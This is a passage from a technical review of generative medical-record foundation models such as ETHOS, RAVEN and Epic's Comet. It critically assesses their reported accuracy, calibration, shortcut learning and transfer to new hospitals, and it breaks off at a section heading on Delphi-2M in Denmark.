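Suppose a patient enters intensive care after an operation, her heart stops on the fourth day, and a coder later records a cardiac arrest. The tokenized record places that code before the ICU admission, so a model forecasting from admission receives the code as input, even though it would not exist yet in real use.

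Renc and colleagues withhold the true billing group and SOFA score when making forecasts, but they describe no such step for diagnosis codes. Without a run that leaves the codes out, it is unknown how much they affect the forecasts, so the ICU results deserve some suspicion. The forecast of death in hospital does not have this problem because it starts from the admission token, which comes before the codes. The problem is milder for thirty-day readmission because the codes describe a stay that is already over, though a working system would have to wait for the coders to finish.

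The billing-group result has a related weakness. Hospitals assign these groups by rule, largely from the stay's diagnosis and procedure codes, which ETHOS had. Renc and colleagues compared ETHOS's score of 84.8% with 52% for a language model that used only discharge notes, and attributed the difference to the breadth of information in their timelines. A simpler explanation is that ETHOS had most of the inputs to the rule. Its score shows that a transformer can learn a billing rule from examples, which has little to do with forecasting a patient's health.

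### A retrained ETHOS scores lower

Two years later, Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London trained ETHOS-type models on the same version of MIMIC-IV. In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, they tested whether it matters how patients' records are fed to the network. ETHOS joins all the records end to end and cuts the result into windows, so people with long records dominate training, and the network can use one patient's history while predicting another's. The Imperial group blocked attention between patients and, in their preferred version, also gave shorter records more weight.

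| AUROC on MIMIC-IV | Original ETHOS | Retrained, attention blocked | Retrained, short records weighted up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.921 | 0.836 | 0.868 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.927 | 0.886 | 0.888 |
| Return to intensive care | 0.807 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

These results are not quite failed replications. Placidi and colleagues used a newer version of the ETHOS code, trained on 80% of patients instead of the original's 90%, and discarded rollouts that hit a length limit before reaching an outcome. The figures also come from a single training run of each version.

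The scoring also differs, and this could matter more than the other differences. Both groups ran 20 rollouts per case. Placidi and colleagues calculated the AUROC directly from the resulting risk estimates, many of which are tied at zero. Renc and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through their points, assuming that the underlying scores follow two bell-shaped distributions.

An invented example shows how much the two methods can differ. Suppose at least one rollout ends in death for 60% of the patients who die and for 5% of those who survive. Everyone else has an estimated risk of zero. The direct calculation counts every comparison among them as half correct and gives an AUROC of about 0.78. A smooth curve through the same point, assuming bell curves of equal width for the two groups, gives 0.91. The curve estimates what the model might achieve with unlimited rollouts. It is reasonable to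 want that estimate, but it relies on the assumed curve shape where the simulation gave no information.

So the original figures are probably near the top of what this kind of model achieves when someone else trains and scores it, but the lower figures don't refute them. The figures also depend on details that abstracts rarely mention. When Placidi and colleagues replaced the ETHOS tokens with their own scheme, keeping the same hospital and network design, the AUROC for death in hospital fell from 0.836 to 0.739. Their reweighting brought it back up to 0.831. On a newer release of MIMIC-IV with ETHOS tokens, the same reweighting made no useful difference (0.855 without it, 0.851 with it).

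### ARES and the early-warning scores

In 2025, Renc and colleagues compared the later system, ARES, with early-warning scores that hospitals already use, such as NEWS and MEWS. These scores add up points for vital signs that cross fixed thresholds. They also compared ARES with MEDS-Tab, software that turns patient records into a table and trains a conventional model for each outcome.

Three tasks involved emergency department patients: predicting whether a patient at triage would need admission, whether a critical outcome would follow within 12 hours, and whether a discharged patient would return within 72 hours. ETHOS had the highest AUROC on each. Early-warning scores were available only for the first two tasks, because they are meant for patients still in the hospital.

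A model that draws on a patient's whole recorded history should easily outperform those scores. MEDS-Tab is a better comparison because it learned from labelled examples at the same hospital. At admission, ETHOS predicted death, intensive care, an unusually long stay and the combination of all three better than MEDS-Tab did. It also did better in every racial group that Renc and colleagues examined, with the largest gains for Asian and Hispanic patients.

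Renc and colleagues' evidence on calibration is harder to interpret. They report Brier scores (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened) of 0.01 to 0.14, which they call good to excellent. But a rare outcome produces a low Brier score almost automatically. Only 1.85% of the admissions ended in death, so giving every patient a risk of 1.85% would score 0.018. For the combined outcome, which had a rate of 20.39%, the same approach would score 0.16. The calibration curves are better evidence, and they support the claim at this one hospital.

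### Los Angeles, disease by disease

Both versions of ETHOS used a random split, with training and test patients drawn from the same years. *Zero-shot medical event prediction using a generative pretrained transformer* (Redekop, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a somewhat harder test. It drew on two decades of records for 2.4 million people at UCLA Health, with those from before 2022 used for training and later ones for testing. Splitting by date exposes the model to new drugs, new coding habits and other changes. This is closer to how a hospital would use a model, although the training data may have included earlier records for some of the test patients.

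For 12 diseases, Redekop and colleagues cut off each patient's history three or six months before the diagnosis and had the model continue it. They checked whether the disease was among the model's N most probable forecasts at each step, with N at 1, 5, 10 or 20. With a larger N, the model catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

The model predicted heart failure well. Three months ahead, with N at 1, it flagged 5.7% of the people who were later diagnosed and 0.16% of those who weren't. With N at 20, it flagged 53.6% and 10.3%, so a person who would develop heart failure was about five times as likely to be flagged as one who wouldn't. Both rates were slightly worse with the cut-off moved back to six months, at 48.0% and 13.0%.

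The model predicted chronic kidney disease poorly. At N = 20 it caught 84.1% of cases but also flagged 68.5% of people without the disease. For cancers and other growths, taken as one category, the figures were similar, at 79.1% and 56.8%. Predictions that flag most people without the condition are of little use. The abstract's summary of high true positives with low false positives fits heart failure but not these conditions.

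Redekop and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted all the codes recorded at a patient's next visit. On average, 61.4% of the codes it predicted appeared, and it predicted 52.4% of the codes that appeared. These figures may overstate how well the model anticipates new codes, because much of what appears at a patient's next visit was already there at the last one. They found that an earlier heart failure code was among those the model relied on most to predict heart failure.

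### Repeating the chart

Gao and colleagues, who developed RAVEN, did more than most to address this problem. They gave repeated diagnoses less weight in training and devised the on-time ratio, which measures whether predictions arrive early enough to be useful.

Suppose a model is run at every visit for ten patients who develop heart failure at some point in their records. It eventually flags eight of them, three for the first time at or before the first recorded diagnosis and five only afterwards. By the usual measure the model has found 80% of the patients, but its on-time ratio is 30%, because it flagged only three of the ten by the time the diagnosis was recorded.

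Gao and colleagues trained the model with several strengths of down-weighting. The on-time ratio for heart attacks nearly doubled between no down-weighting and the strongest setting, and it also rose for heart failure, knee osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The AUPRC over all visits, including repeats, tended to fall, so anyone choosing a model by that measure would have picked one that was worse at giving warning.

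The effect on forecasts of new disease was much smaller. In a test limited to people who did not yet have the disease, down-weighting raised the average AUROC from 0.772 to 0.780 at two years and from 0.751 to 0.752 at five years. The strongest setting lowered the five-year AUROC for pancreatic cancer by 0.046. Most of the protection against inflated scores therefore comes from excluding existing cases from the test set, because a model then cannot improve its score by repeating diagnoses already in the chart, however it was trained.

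### Seven diseases at NYU

That stricter test, by Gao and colleagues, is the most careful of the single-hospital evaluations. They used outpatient and inpatient records from 1.29 million NYU Langone patients, spanning 2013 to 2023, and held out 15% of them for testing. They made forecasts at many points in each patient's record, each based on the previous year of history. They excluded points where the disease already appeared in that history or appeared within the following year, since a doctor may already have been investigating it. A "two-year" forecast therefore covers only first diagnoses made in the second year.

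The researchers compared RAVEN with three rollout models trained on the same data and with MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical language model from Google. They also compared it with a supervised model, a BERT network that they pretrained to fill in hidden parts of the same patients' records and then fine-tuned with labels for each disease and horizon.

| Two-year AUROC | RAVEN | Best of three rollout models | MedGemma | Fine-tuned BERT |
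|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 0.789 | 0.704 | 0.620 | 0.731 |
| Knee osteoarthritis | 0.726 | 0.672 | 0.642 | 0.744 |
| COPD | 0.691 | 0.629 | 0.589 | 0.704 |
| Heart failure | 0.857 | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.862 |
| Heart attack | 0.793 | 0.604 | 0.748 | 0.818 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.693 | 0.502 | 0.620 | 0.607 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.910 | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.780 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.767 |

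The rollout models averaged 0.626, 0.642 and 0.662. They did no better than chance on pancreatic cancer, which is unsurprising because 64 simulations are too few to reliably pick up an event that follows one forecast in 2,000.

RAVEN's average is higher than that of the fine-tuned BERT, even though RAVEN was given no labels. The difference comes from pancreatic cancer, and without it both models average 0.794. The pancreatic test had only 103 patients with the disease, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap. At five years, BERT was slightly ahead, at 0.757 to 0.752.

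BERT also had the better average AUPRC, with 0.046 against RAVEN's 0.040 for two years and 0.136 against 0.116 for five. AUPRC is higher when a model puts real cases at the top of the list, where a hospital with limited staff would look. With dementia, for example, RAVEN ranked patients better overall, but BERT had the higher AUPRC. RAVEN therefore roughly matched a supervised model in overall ranking and fell somewhat short of it near the top.

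The model's raw scores were unusable as probabilities. For every disease and both horizons, they had a worse Brier score than assigning everyone the average risk. The average calibration error for dementia at two years was 0.75 percentage points, equal to the frequency of the disease, as would happen if nearly everyone's score were close to zero.

### How much is age and sex?

The prostate cancer AUROC of 0.910 may overstate the model's predictive skill, because the test included women. About two in five of the NYU test patients were men, so ranking every man above every woman would give an AUROC of about 0.8 by sex alone. The dementia score may also overstate the model's skill, since a model could achieve most of it by telling 75-year-olds from 35-year-olds.

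To check for this, Gao and colleagues trained simple supervised models on age, sex, race, ethnicity and counts of past codes and visits. They also repeated the tests within groups of patients of the same sex and similar age.

| Group | RAVEN, whole population | RAVEN, this group | Best simple model, this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, women 60–70 | 0.857 | 0.771 | 0.641 |
| Dementia, women 70–80 | 0.789 | 0.593 | 0.586 |
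| Prostate cancer, men 60–70 | 0.910 | 0.592 | 0.542 |

For heart failure, RAVEN beat the simple models in all 16 groups, typically by about 0.11 AUROC, so it must be using something in the medical history. For dementia and prostate cancer, most of the headline AUROC disappears in this comparison. Among women in their seventies, the group whose doctors might want a dementia forecast, RAVEN was barely ahead of a model given their age and how often they had been seen.

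Across all the diseases, RAVEN came out ahead in 73 of 88 groups. It also led in all 12 tests on broader eligible populations, such as people over 65 for dementia and men for prostate cancer. Gao and colleagues conclude that demographic shortcuts don't explain the results. Their conclusion holds for RAVEN's advantage over the simple models, but not for the size of the AUROCs in the main table, which for some diseases depends heavily on age and sex.

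### What an alert would catch

A clinic can't act on an AUROC, so Gao and colleagues also estimated how many cases staff would catch by reviewing the 5% of forecasts with the highest risk. At two years, they would catch 37% of new heart failure cases, 34% of prostate cancer cases and 29% of dementia cases, roughly six to seven times as many as by reviewing a random 5%.

Most of the forecasts would be false alarms. The heart failure list would contain about 13,000 forecasts, of which 8% would be correct, compared with 4% for dementia and 2% for prostate cancer. Pancreatic cancer is so rare that staff would review about 550 alerts for each true case they found, and they would still miss more than four-fifths of the cases.

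The forecasts with the highest predicted risk come true more often. Of the 100 ranked highest for heart failure, 27 came true, against a base rate of 1.1%. One patient can supply several of these forecasts, so the interval around that 27% is wide (16% to 38%). Whether a one-in-twelve or one-in-four chance justifies a scan or a phone call depends on the disease and on what the clinic can offer. A cheap blood test might be worthwhile at those odds. Nobody in this study contacted a patient, so it can't show whether earlier warning would have changed anything.

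### Prompting a language model instead

Gao and colleagues tested MedGemma without training it on NYU's records. They wrote each patient's history as structured text, prompted the model for the probability of the disease and averaged up to 50 responses. When a history was too long, they kept the most recent part.

On heart attacks MedGemma reached 0.748, far better than any of the rollout models, which suggests that general medical knowledge is informative about risk. On prostate cancer it reached only 0.659, well below the score of about 0.8 available from the patient's sex. MedGemma surely encodes the fact that prostate cancer affects only male patients, so the low score suggests that it has trouble turning knowledge into consistent numbers across thousands of patients. An ill-suited prompt is not an obvious explanation, because Gao and colleagues had chosen their prompting method on the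 prostate cancer task.

The first ETHOS paper included a smaller comparison of this kind. Renc and colleagues gave GPT-4o the tokenized timelines of 2,000 patients, explained the tokens, and asked for each patient's chance of readmission. ETHOS did clearly better. Both comparisons used language models much weaker than newer ones and relied on prompting alone. They show that a dedicated model trained on a hospital's own records outperformed those particular systems, but I don't expect the same margins against the general models of late 2026.

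### More patients or a larger network

The number of patients at a single hospital limits how large its model can usefully be. Gao and colleagues trained more than 80 versions of RAVEN, with between 0.7 million and 849 million parameters, on 10%, 25%, 50% or all of the training data. They trained each version until it stopped improving, which took 10 to 20 passes over the same records. For a fixed set of patients, larger models predicted held-out visits better up to a point, beyond which they overfit. The best size grew with the amount of data, and for the full dataset they chose 144 million parameters, which is very small compared with typical language models.

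Disease forecasts improved with training data from more patients, but not steadily. The average two-year AUROC was 0.755 with a tenth of the data, 0.771 with a quarter, 0.764 with half and 0.780 with all of it. Enlarging the network helped mainly when it was very small. The five-year AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.748 as the network grew from 0.7 to 2.8 million parameters, but reached only 0.755 with a network 300 times larger than that.

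Gao and colleagues infer that a health system would gain more from more patient data than from a larger model. Their results tend to support this, but ten times as much data raised AUROC by only 0.025 to 0.029, and one hospital cannot easily find ten times as many patients. Pooling records from several health systems is the obvious way to get them.

### One model, many questions, one hospital

The evidence that one pretrained model can handle many prediction tasks is fairly strong. Gao and colleagues had to fine-tune BERT 14 times to cover seven diseases at two time horizons, while RAVEN ranked patients about as well without fine-tuning. ETHOS forecast deaths, readmissions and lengths of stay after one round of training. A hospital that already has such a model can use it to predict a new outcome in an afternoon, provided that the model's vocabulary covers the outcome and someone checks the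 predictions.

Tests at the training hospital don't show whether a model would work at another hospital, partly because its vocabulary may be specific to the first. RAVEN's drug tokens are NYU's own internal codes. The held-out NYU patients' records use the same codes, so the test could not show how RAVEN handles prescriptions coded in a different system. The date-based split at UCLA tests whether a model still works on records from a later period, but the codes and clinics stay the same.

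Papers in this field can also use "generalize" to describe a method rather than a trained model, which is easy to misread. Placidi and colleagues report that their gains generalize to the eICU database and to surgical records from Seoul, but they trained a new model from scratch on each dataset, with its own vocabulary and cut-points, and never moved a trained model from one hospital to another. The method gave mixed results, with an AUROC of only 0.649 to 0.688 for death in hospital on eICU, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison with Boston.

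In 2024, Renc and colleagues described ETHOS as "not yet generalizable" because hospitals collect different data, in different ways, from different populations. They suggested that a system that translates one hospital's tokens into another's might eventually solve this problem.

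## Models trained on many hospitals at once

Records from a single hospital can't show which patterns come from disease and which come from the hospital's own practices. Suppose doctors at hospital A order a lactate test only when a patient worries them, while hospital B tests everyone it admits. A model trained at A learns that a lactate order is a bad sign, whatever the result. At B, it would flag almost every patient as high risk.

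Training on both hospitals could fix this in two ways. The model might give the order less weight and rely more on the result, which should also help at a third hospital. Or it might learn to recognise each hospital from other features of its records, such as its departments, and treat the order differently in each. That would help at a third hospital only if it resembles A or B in the relevant ways. Both solutions improve next-event prediction during training, so pooling records doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the first, more useful one.

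Pooling has another benefit when the hospitals share patients, because linked records can include readmissions and diagnoses that happened elsewhere.

### Comet and the Cosmos database

Epic's Comet models, introduced in August 2025, are the largest attempt to pool records from many hospitals. They use Cosmos, a database in which health systems that run Epic's software combine de-identified records. At the time, it held more than 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters from 310 health systems in the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. Epic merges each patient's records from different systems into one timeline.

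Waxler and colleagues kept adults who had at least two face-to-face encounters within a two-year span between January 2012 and April 2025. That left 118 million patients, with 115 billion medical events that became 151 billion tokens. About 42% of the patients had records from more than one organisation. The filter removes many people who get most of their care elsewhere, but a hospital using the model would still have to treat them.

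The tokens largely follow the ETHOS scheme and cover diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory results, billed procedures and visits, but not vital signs or notes. The cut-points for the ten quantile tokens come from the pooled data, separately for each test and unit. The Q9 token for lactate therefore covers the same range of values at every hospital that uses the same unit.

### Choosing the size of the model

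For a fixed amount of computing, a larger network can process fewer tokens during training. To find the best balance, Waxler and colleagues set four computing budgets and trained networks of different sizes within each, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters. Plotting the training error against network size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget, and the bottom of the curve marked the best size. They then fitted power laws to show how the best number of parameters $N$ and of training tokens $D$ grow with the computing budget $C$:

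$$N_{\text{opt}}=A\,C^{0.520},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}=B\,C^{0.512}$$

With ten times the compute, model size and the number of training tokens should each grow about 3.3-fold. These scaling exponents are close to those for language models, but the best ratio of about 1,000 training tokens per parameter is much higher than for text.

They used these laws to train three models, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest, Comet-L, was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, or about 12 passes over the training data. Larger models usually predicted better. For readmission within 30 days, AUROC was 0.706 for the smallest model, 0.723 for the middle one and 0.770 for the largest.

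These gains came from larger networks and longer training, so they don't show how much pooling data from many health systems helps. Waxler and colleagues never trained a Comet model on fewer health systems for comparison. RAVEN improved with more patients, but all of them came from NYU. Another group found only a modest gain from pooling three intensive-care datasets. A direct test would be to train models on equal numbers of patients from one, ten and 300 health systems, then compare them at a system that had supplied none of the data.

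### Comet against models trained on labels

For each task, Waxler and colleagues trained conventional models on up to 5 million labelled patient histories. Comet used no labels and predicted from rollouts, usually 20 to 80 per patient. According to Epic's *Comet a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights*, the model outperformed the specialised ones in most of 78 cases. But Waxler and colleagues report a nearly even split for disease risk and readmission.

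| AUROC comparisons | Comet-L higher | Equal | Supervised model higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in type 2 diabetes | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Outcomes in high blood pressure | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Outcomes in patients treated for high blood fats | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| New disease in the general population | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 22 |

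Comet-L also had smaller errors in predicting length of stay and the number of visits in the next year. It performed worst on patients starting a drug for high blood fats, where it lost every comparison, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why. In predicting a heart attack within a year, for example, it scored 0.809, against 0.855 for the supervised model.

Comet-L won all 18 tests of differential diagnosis, which account for much of the claimed majority. In each test, every patient later received one of nine related diagnoses, and the models had to predict which patients would receive a particular one. Comet-L's AUROC ranged from 0.594 for acute pancreatitis to 0.873 for alcoholic liver disease, while the supervised models scored between 0.438 and 0.609. However, the supervised models had been trained to find each disease in a much broader pool of patients, not to separate it from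 similar diseases, so it is unsurprising that they did little better than chance. Some of Comet's early warnings may also reflect tests that doctors had already ordered because they suspected the disease.

Comet compares better on new diseases by AUPRC than by AUROC, with the higher AUPRC in all six comparisons. For heart attacks, it had a lower AUROC (0.801 versus 0.852) but a higher AUPRC (0.092 versus 0.063). Sampling error could produce this pattern, because with only 60 rollouts many low-risk patients tie at zero. Those ties lower AUROC but affect AUPRC less, because AUPRC depends more on the patients ranked highest. Waxler and colleagues also suspect that these rare outcomes need more rollouts.

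Most of the supervised models were also at a disadvantage because they received only a count of each token in the patient's history. Different laboratory tests share the same quantile tokens, so the counts can show that someone had four creatinine tests and six results in Q9, but not whether the creatinine was high. Creatinine is a standard measure of kidney function, so this missing information may partly explain why Comet-L did better in seven of the eight comparisons on worsening kidney disease and tied in the other. A supervised transformer could have used the full sequence, but Waxler and colleagues trained one for only some of the tasks.

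Comet-L's expected calibration error for the number of visits in the next year was between 0.4 and 5.1 percentage points. Calibration was not reported for the disease risks. These risks can also be wrong because some rollouts reach their 2,000-token limit before the end of the prediction window, and the calculation drops them unless the disease has already appeared. Suppose 6 of 60 rollouts contain the disease, 34 reach the end of a two-year window without it, and 20 stop early without it. The estimate is then 6/40, or 15%, whereas counting the unfinished rollouts as disease-free would give 10%. Patients with the busiest records are the most exposed to this error.

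### DT-Transformer at Mass General Brigham

Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Transformer*, built a model of the same type as Delphi-2M from 57.1 million entries in the records of Mass General Brigham, which has 11 hospitals and more than 200 outpatient clinics. The model uses the first occurrence of each diagnosis, along with age, sex, smoking and drinking. It has 2.2 million parameters and was trained on 1.69 million patients, far fewer than Comet-L in both cases.

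They tested it on 99,903 other patients from the same system. They calculated AUROC among people of the same sex within five-year age bands.

| Time to diagnosis | Median AUROC across diseases | Baseline using age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Next event (typically 42 days) | 0.871 | 0.657 |
| 6 months | 0.788 | 0.654 |
| 1 year | 0.767 | 0.652 |
| 2 years | 0.733 | 0.654 |
| 3 years | 0.706 | 0.650 |

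Results at longer horizons are a better guide to early warning than the 0.871 in the abstract, because a doctor may already be investigating a disease that enters the record six weeks later. By three years, the model has lost most of its advantage over predictions based on age and sex. Zhu and colleagues suggest that care outside the network, which their data still don't include, may contribute to the decline.

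In a second test, the model received records up to the end of 2022 and predicted first diagnoses made in 2024. The median AUROC was 0.713, only slightly below the one- and two-year results, so the model's performance seems to have declined little over time. Most of the 1.52 million people in this test were also in the training set, though the training data did not include their 2024 diagnoses. The model barely beat the age-and-sex baseline for cancers and other growths (0.657 against 0.641), and it did worse than the baseline for death (0.693 against 0.716).

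When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the input records by keeping repeated diagnoses, AUROC on the held-out patients fell by 0.014 to 0.020. Repeats made up 77% of the diagnosis tokens, and about half of them came within 30 days of the previous entry for the same disease. Most were probably further entries for the same episode of illness.

### PedsFM in children's intensive care

Pooling data is useful for studying children in intensive care because no single hospital treats very many of them. *PEDSFM* (Chanci, Abed and colleagues, 2026) combined 76,652 hospital stays from three hospitals in two US health systems. The model has 86.6 million parameters and was trained on 237 million tokens, less than 0.2% of Comet's training data.

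PedsFM's main innovation is to keep measurements as numbers rather than sorting them into bands. Bands calculated over all ages would lose important information, because a heart rate of 150 is normal in a baby but alarming in a teenager. The model predicts a probability distribution for the next value, using a weighted mixture of bell curves. Users can read the chance that a result will cross any threshold directly from this distribution, without rollouts.

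| Zero-shot task | PedsFM AUROC | Supervised AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of admission | 0.868 | 0.960 |
| Starting a drug to raise blood pressure | 0.814 | 0.947 |
| High lactate | 0.954 | 0.930 |
| Low platelets | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| High bilirubin | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| High glucose | 0.877 | 0.835 |

PedsFM did better than the supervised model in all four laboratory comparisons, but its predictions were barely forecasts, because it made them when staff collected the sample, typically 29 minutes before the result. The supervised model also lacked the patient's most recent result, which is often the best guide to the next one. It received only the mean, median, minimum, maximum and spread of earlier values.

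The model performed poorly on the two tasks that required rollouts. For death, its AUPRC was 0.260, against 0.594 for the supervised model. Chanci and colleagues point to sampling error, mistakes that accumulate over a long simulation, and the small dataset. The sampling temperature of 0.5 may also have contributed, because it squares each token's probability and rescales the results. If death has a probability of 10% and the only alternative has 90%, the program draws death only 1.2% of the time. The share of rollouts ending in death therefore no longer matches the model's own estimate of the risk. A linear probe on the same network performed about as well as the supervised model on both tasks, so the network had learned useful information that the rollouts did not recover.

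### Held-out patients and held-out hospitals

None of these three studies tested its model at a hospital that had supplied no training data.

| | Comet | DT-Transformer | PedsFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | 310 health systems | 11 hospitals in one system | 3 hospitals in two systems |
| Patients held out | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Tested on a later period | No | Yes | No |
| Whole hospitals held out | No | No | No |
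| Results for each hospital | None | None | None |

All three models are therefore zero-shot by task but not by site. The lactate example shows why a random tenth of the patients from 310 health systems isn't varied enough to stand in for a new hospital.

Suppose 20% of the patients who get a lactate test at hospital A die, compared with 2% at hospital B, where everyone gets one. A model trained on 90% of the patients from both hospitals learns the two death rates and uses departments to tell the hospitals apart. The other 10% of patients passed through the same departments, so the death rates it predicts for them are almost exactly right. Hospital C also tests everyone, and 2% of its patients die, but its departments look like those at A, so the model predicts that 20% will die. Testing the model on another million patients from A and B would measure its accuracy at those hospitals more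 precisely, but would not reveal this error.

Comet has no token that names the hospital, but its vocabulary includes 299 tokens for department specialties. Only 32% of encounters in its data have a recorded chief complaint, and hospitals probably differ in how often they record one. A billion-parameter network could well learn to recognise many of the health systems from such clues.

Researchers could test whether these models generalise to new hospitals by removing, say, 31 whole health systems from the training data and using them only for evaluation. They would also have to exclude patients who had attended any of the other systems, which complicates the test because 42% of patients have records from several. In *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky*, Bedi, Fries and Shah call for this general kind of test, in which researchers apply a model to a fundamentally different patient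 population without retraining it.

### What a pooled score can hide

A pooled score can also be misleading for hospitals that did supply training data. Suppose a model gives every tested patient at hospital A a 20% risk of death and every tested patient at hospital B a 2% risk, and these match the actual death rates. Its AUROC is 0.5 at each hospital because all the patients there get the same risk. But with 1,000 patients from each, the AUROC across all 2,000 is 0.73, because most of the deaths were at A and more of the survivors were at B.

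Calibration errors can cancel in the same way. A model that gave all 2,000 patients an 11% risk of death would correctly predict 220 deaths in total, but it would badly underestimate the risk at hospital A and overestimate it at hospital B.

Averaging the hospitals' separate scores avoids the first problem but can still hide failures. If a model had an AUROC of 0.85 at 290 health systems and 0.60 at the other 20, the average would be 0.83. A patient at one of those 20 would get little benefit from the model's better performance elsewhere. Waxler and colleagues broke down the results for five of Comet's tasks by demographic group, but each group's score still combines patients from all the hospitals.

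### From Comet to Curiosity

Epic now calls the model Curiosity and planned to open it to researchers at Cosmos organisations from February 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that 20 healthcare organisations were working to validate it in August, and that Epic planned to build it into its record software in March 2027. Epic has promised an evaluation for each specific use before hospitals rely on the model daily.

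Researchers at Yale ran one of the first evaluations outside the company, *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*. They used Curiosity to forecast the next 30 days for 3,000 adults who had gone home from an emergency department in 2022 after treatment for abdominal pain. It predicted hospital admission after a return visit better than a conventional machine learning model did, and it was also more accurate about the whole sequence of later care. Yale is not fully independent of the company, since two of its researchers co-wrote the original Comet paper. The patients came from Cosmos but were not in the training set, so this was another test on new patients rather than new hospitals.

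That may be the more relevant test for many of Curiosity's intended users. Epic will offer the model only to organisations that contribute to Cosmos, and many of them will have supplied some of its training data. They need to know how well it works on their own patients, which a pooled score doesn't show. Organisations that join Cosmos after training face a harder problem, because the model was not trained on their records. The 20 validation projects could help both groups if they publish separate results for each hospital, including how closely the predicted risks match what happens.

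## Tests at new sites with no labels and no retraining

Three studies that forecast disease or clinical events tested strict zero-shot transfer, with no training data from the new site and no labels for the task. The tests of Comet, DT-Transformer and PedsFM did not meet both conditions. One of the three studies tested RAVEN, trained on New York data, at Stanford. Another tested Delphi-2M, trained on British data, in Denmark. The third tested an intensive care model, trained on Massachusetts data, at a Boston hospital and 133 others across the United States. On average, all three models ranked patients much better than chance at the new sites.

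To judge these results, it would help to know the same model's score on the same task at the site where it was trained, which shows how much accuracy it lost at the new site. It would also help to know the score of a model trained on local labels, which shows how much accuracy a hospital gives up by not building its own. The Stanford study reports only the score of a locally trained model, and the other two studies report only the score at the original site.

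### RAVEN at Stanford

Gao and colleagues applied RAVEN to the test portion of EHRSHOT, which covers 2,212 Stanford patients, without changing any of its parameters. In each of the six tasks, RAVEN predicts whether a patient leaving hospital will receive a first diagnosis of a particular disease within a year. It uses everything recorded up to the end of the day of discharge. The benchmark excludes patients who already have the disease.

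RAVEN was tested differently at NYU and Stanford, so comparing its scores doesn't show how the change of hospital affected its performance. The NYU tests ignored diagnoses made in the first year, whereas EHRSHOT, the Stanford benchmark, counts them from the first day. For pancreatic cancer, RAVEN scored higher at Stanford (0.786) than at NYU (0.693 at two years), most likely because some Stanford patients went home with a suspicious scan and were diagnosed soon afterwards. For heart attacks, it scored lower at Stanford (0.686 against 0.793). The Stanford patients had all just been in hospital and more than half were over 60, so age and general health were probably less useful for predicting heart attacks there than in the broad NYU population.

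RAVEN received about a quarter of the rows in EHRSHOT, the Stanford dataset. Most of the lost data were vital signs, for which RAVEN has no tokens. The two also use different coding systems for diagnoses and drugs. Gao and colleagues could translate 6,211 of EHRSHOT's 11,598 diagnosis codes and 3,743 of its 5,433 drug codes, which covered 29% of the diagnosis entries and 92% of the drug entries.

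The competing models had the full record. They were a logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting machine and a classifier built on CLMBR-T, Stanford's own pretrained network.

| First diagnosis within a year | RAVEN, best of three versions (95% interval) | Best local model, trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.705 (0.653–0.757) | 0.718 |
| Lupus | 0.763 (0.661–0.872) | 0.793 |
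| Pancreatic cancer | 0.786 (0.694–0.865) | 0.885 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.672 (0.523–0.777) | 0.758 |

The best local model also beat RAVEN on the other two tasks, heart attack and high blood fats. But RAVEN, with no labels and a quarter of the data, still beat at least one of the four fully trained local models on five of the six tasks.

The scores for the rarer diseases are very imprecise because the test set contains only 20 positive cases of lupus and 21 of coeliac disease. AUROC is the average, across positive cases, of the share of disease-free patients ranked below each case. Moving one lupus case from the top of the ranking to the bottom would therefore lower the AUROC by 0.05, which is more than the gap between RAVEN and the best local model. RAVEN might be as good as the local model at predicting lupus, or a good deal worse. Pancreatic cancer is the only disease in the table for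 which the local model's score lies outside RAVEN's interval.

The table also overstates RAVEN's performance, because it shows the best of three versions for each disease. The versions differ in how strongly training reduced the weight of repeated diagnoses. The version without down-weighting did best on hypertension, lupus and coeliac disease, and the one with the strongest down-weighting did best on pancreatic cancer. A hospital without labels could not have known which version would do best. It would presumably have used the intermediate one, which Gao and colleagues had already chosen as their main model at NYU. That choice would have made almost no difference for hypertension (AUROC 0.702) or pancreatic cancer (0.784). For coeliac disease, the AUROC would have been 0.572, not far above guessing, but with only 21 cases this drop is equivalent to about two patients moving from the top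 of the risk ranking to the bottom.

RAVEN looks better against local models trained on only a few labels. Gao and colleagues compared it with these models trained on 1 to 128 examples per class. For hypertension and lupus, RAVEN without down-weighting beat all four kinds of local model at every size. For pancreatic cancer, RAVEN's best version beat them all up to 32 examples per class. A hospital that has just started collecting cases could therefore get a better ranking of patients from the imported model than from its own.

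That advantage doesn't extend to every rare disease. The full EHRSHOT training set has only 62 positive labels for coeliac disease, but the best local model trained on it still outperformed every version of RAVEN, which used no labels.

It is hard to say how much of RAVEN's shortfall comes from the lack of labels, because the local models also had four times as much data per patient and one of them was pretrained at Stanford. Training the local models on the same quarter of the rows that RAVEN used would show how much the lost data matters. If their scores fell to RAVEN's level, better code translation and a wider vocabulary would be more promising than adding labels.

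### Delphi-2M in Denmark

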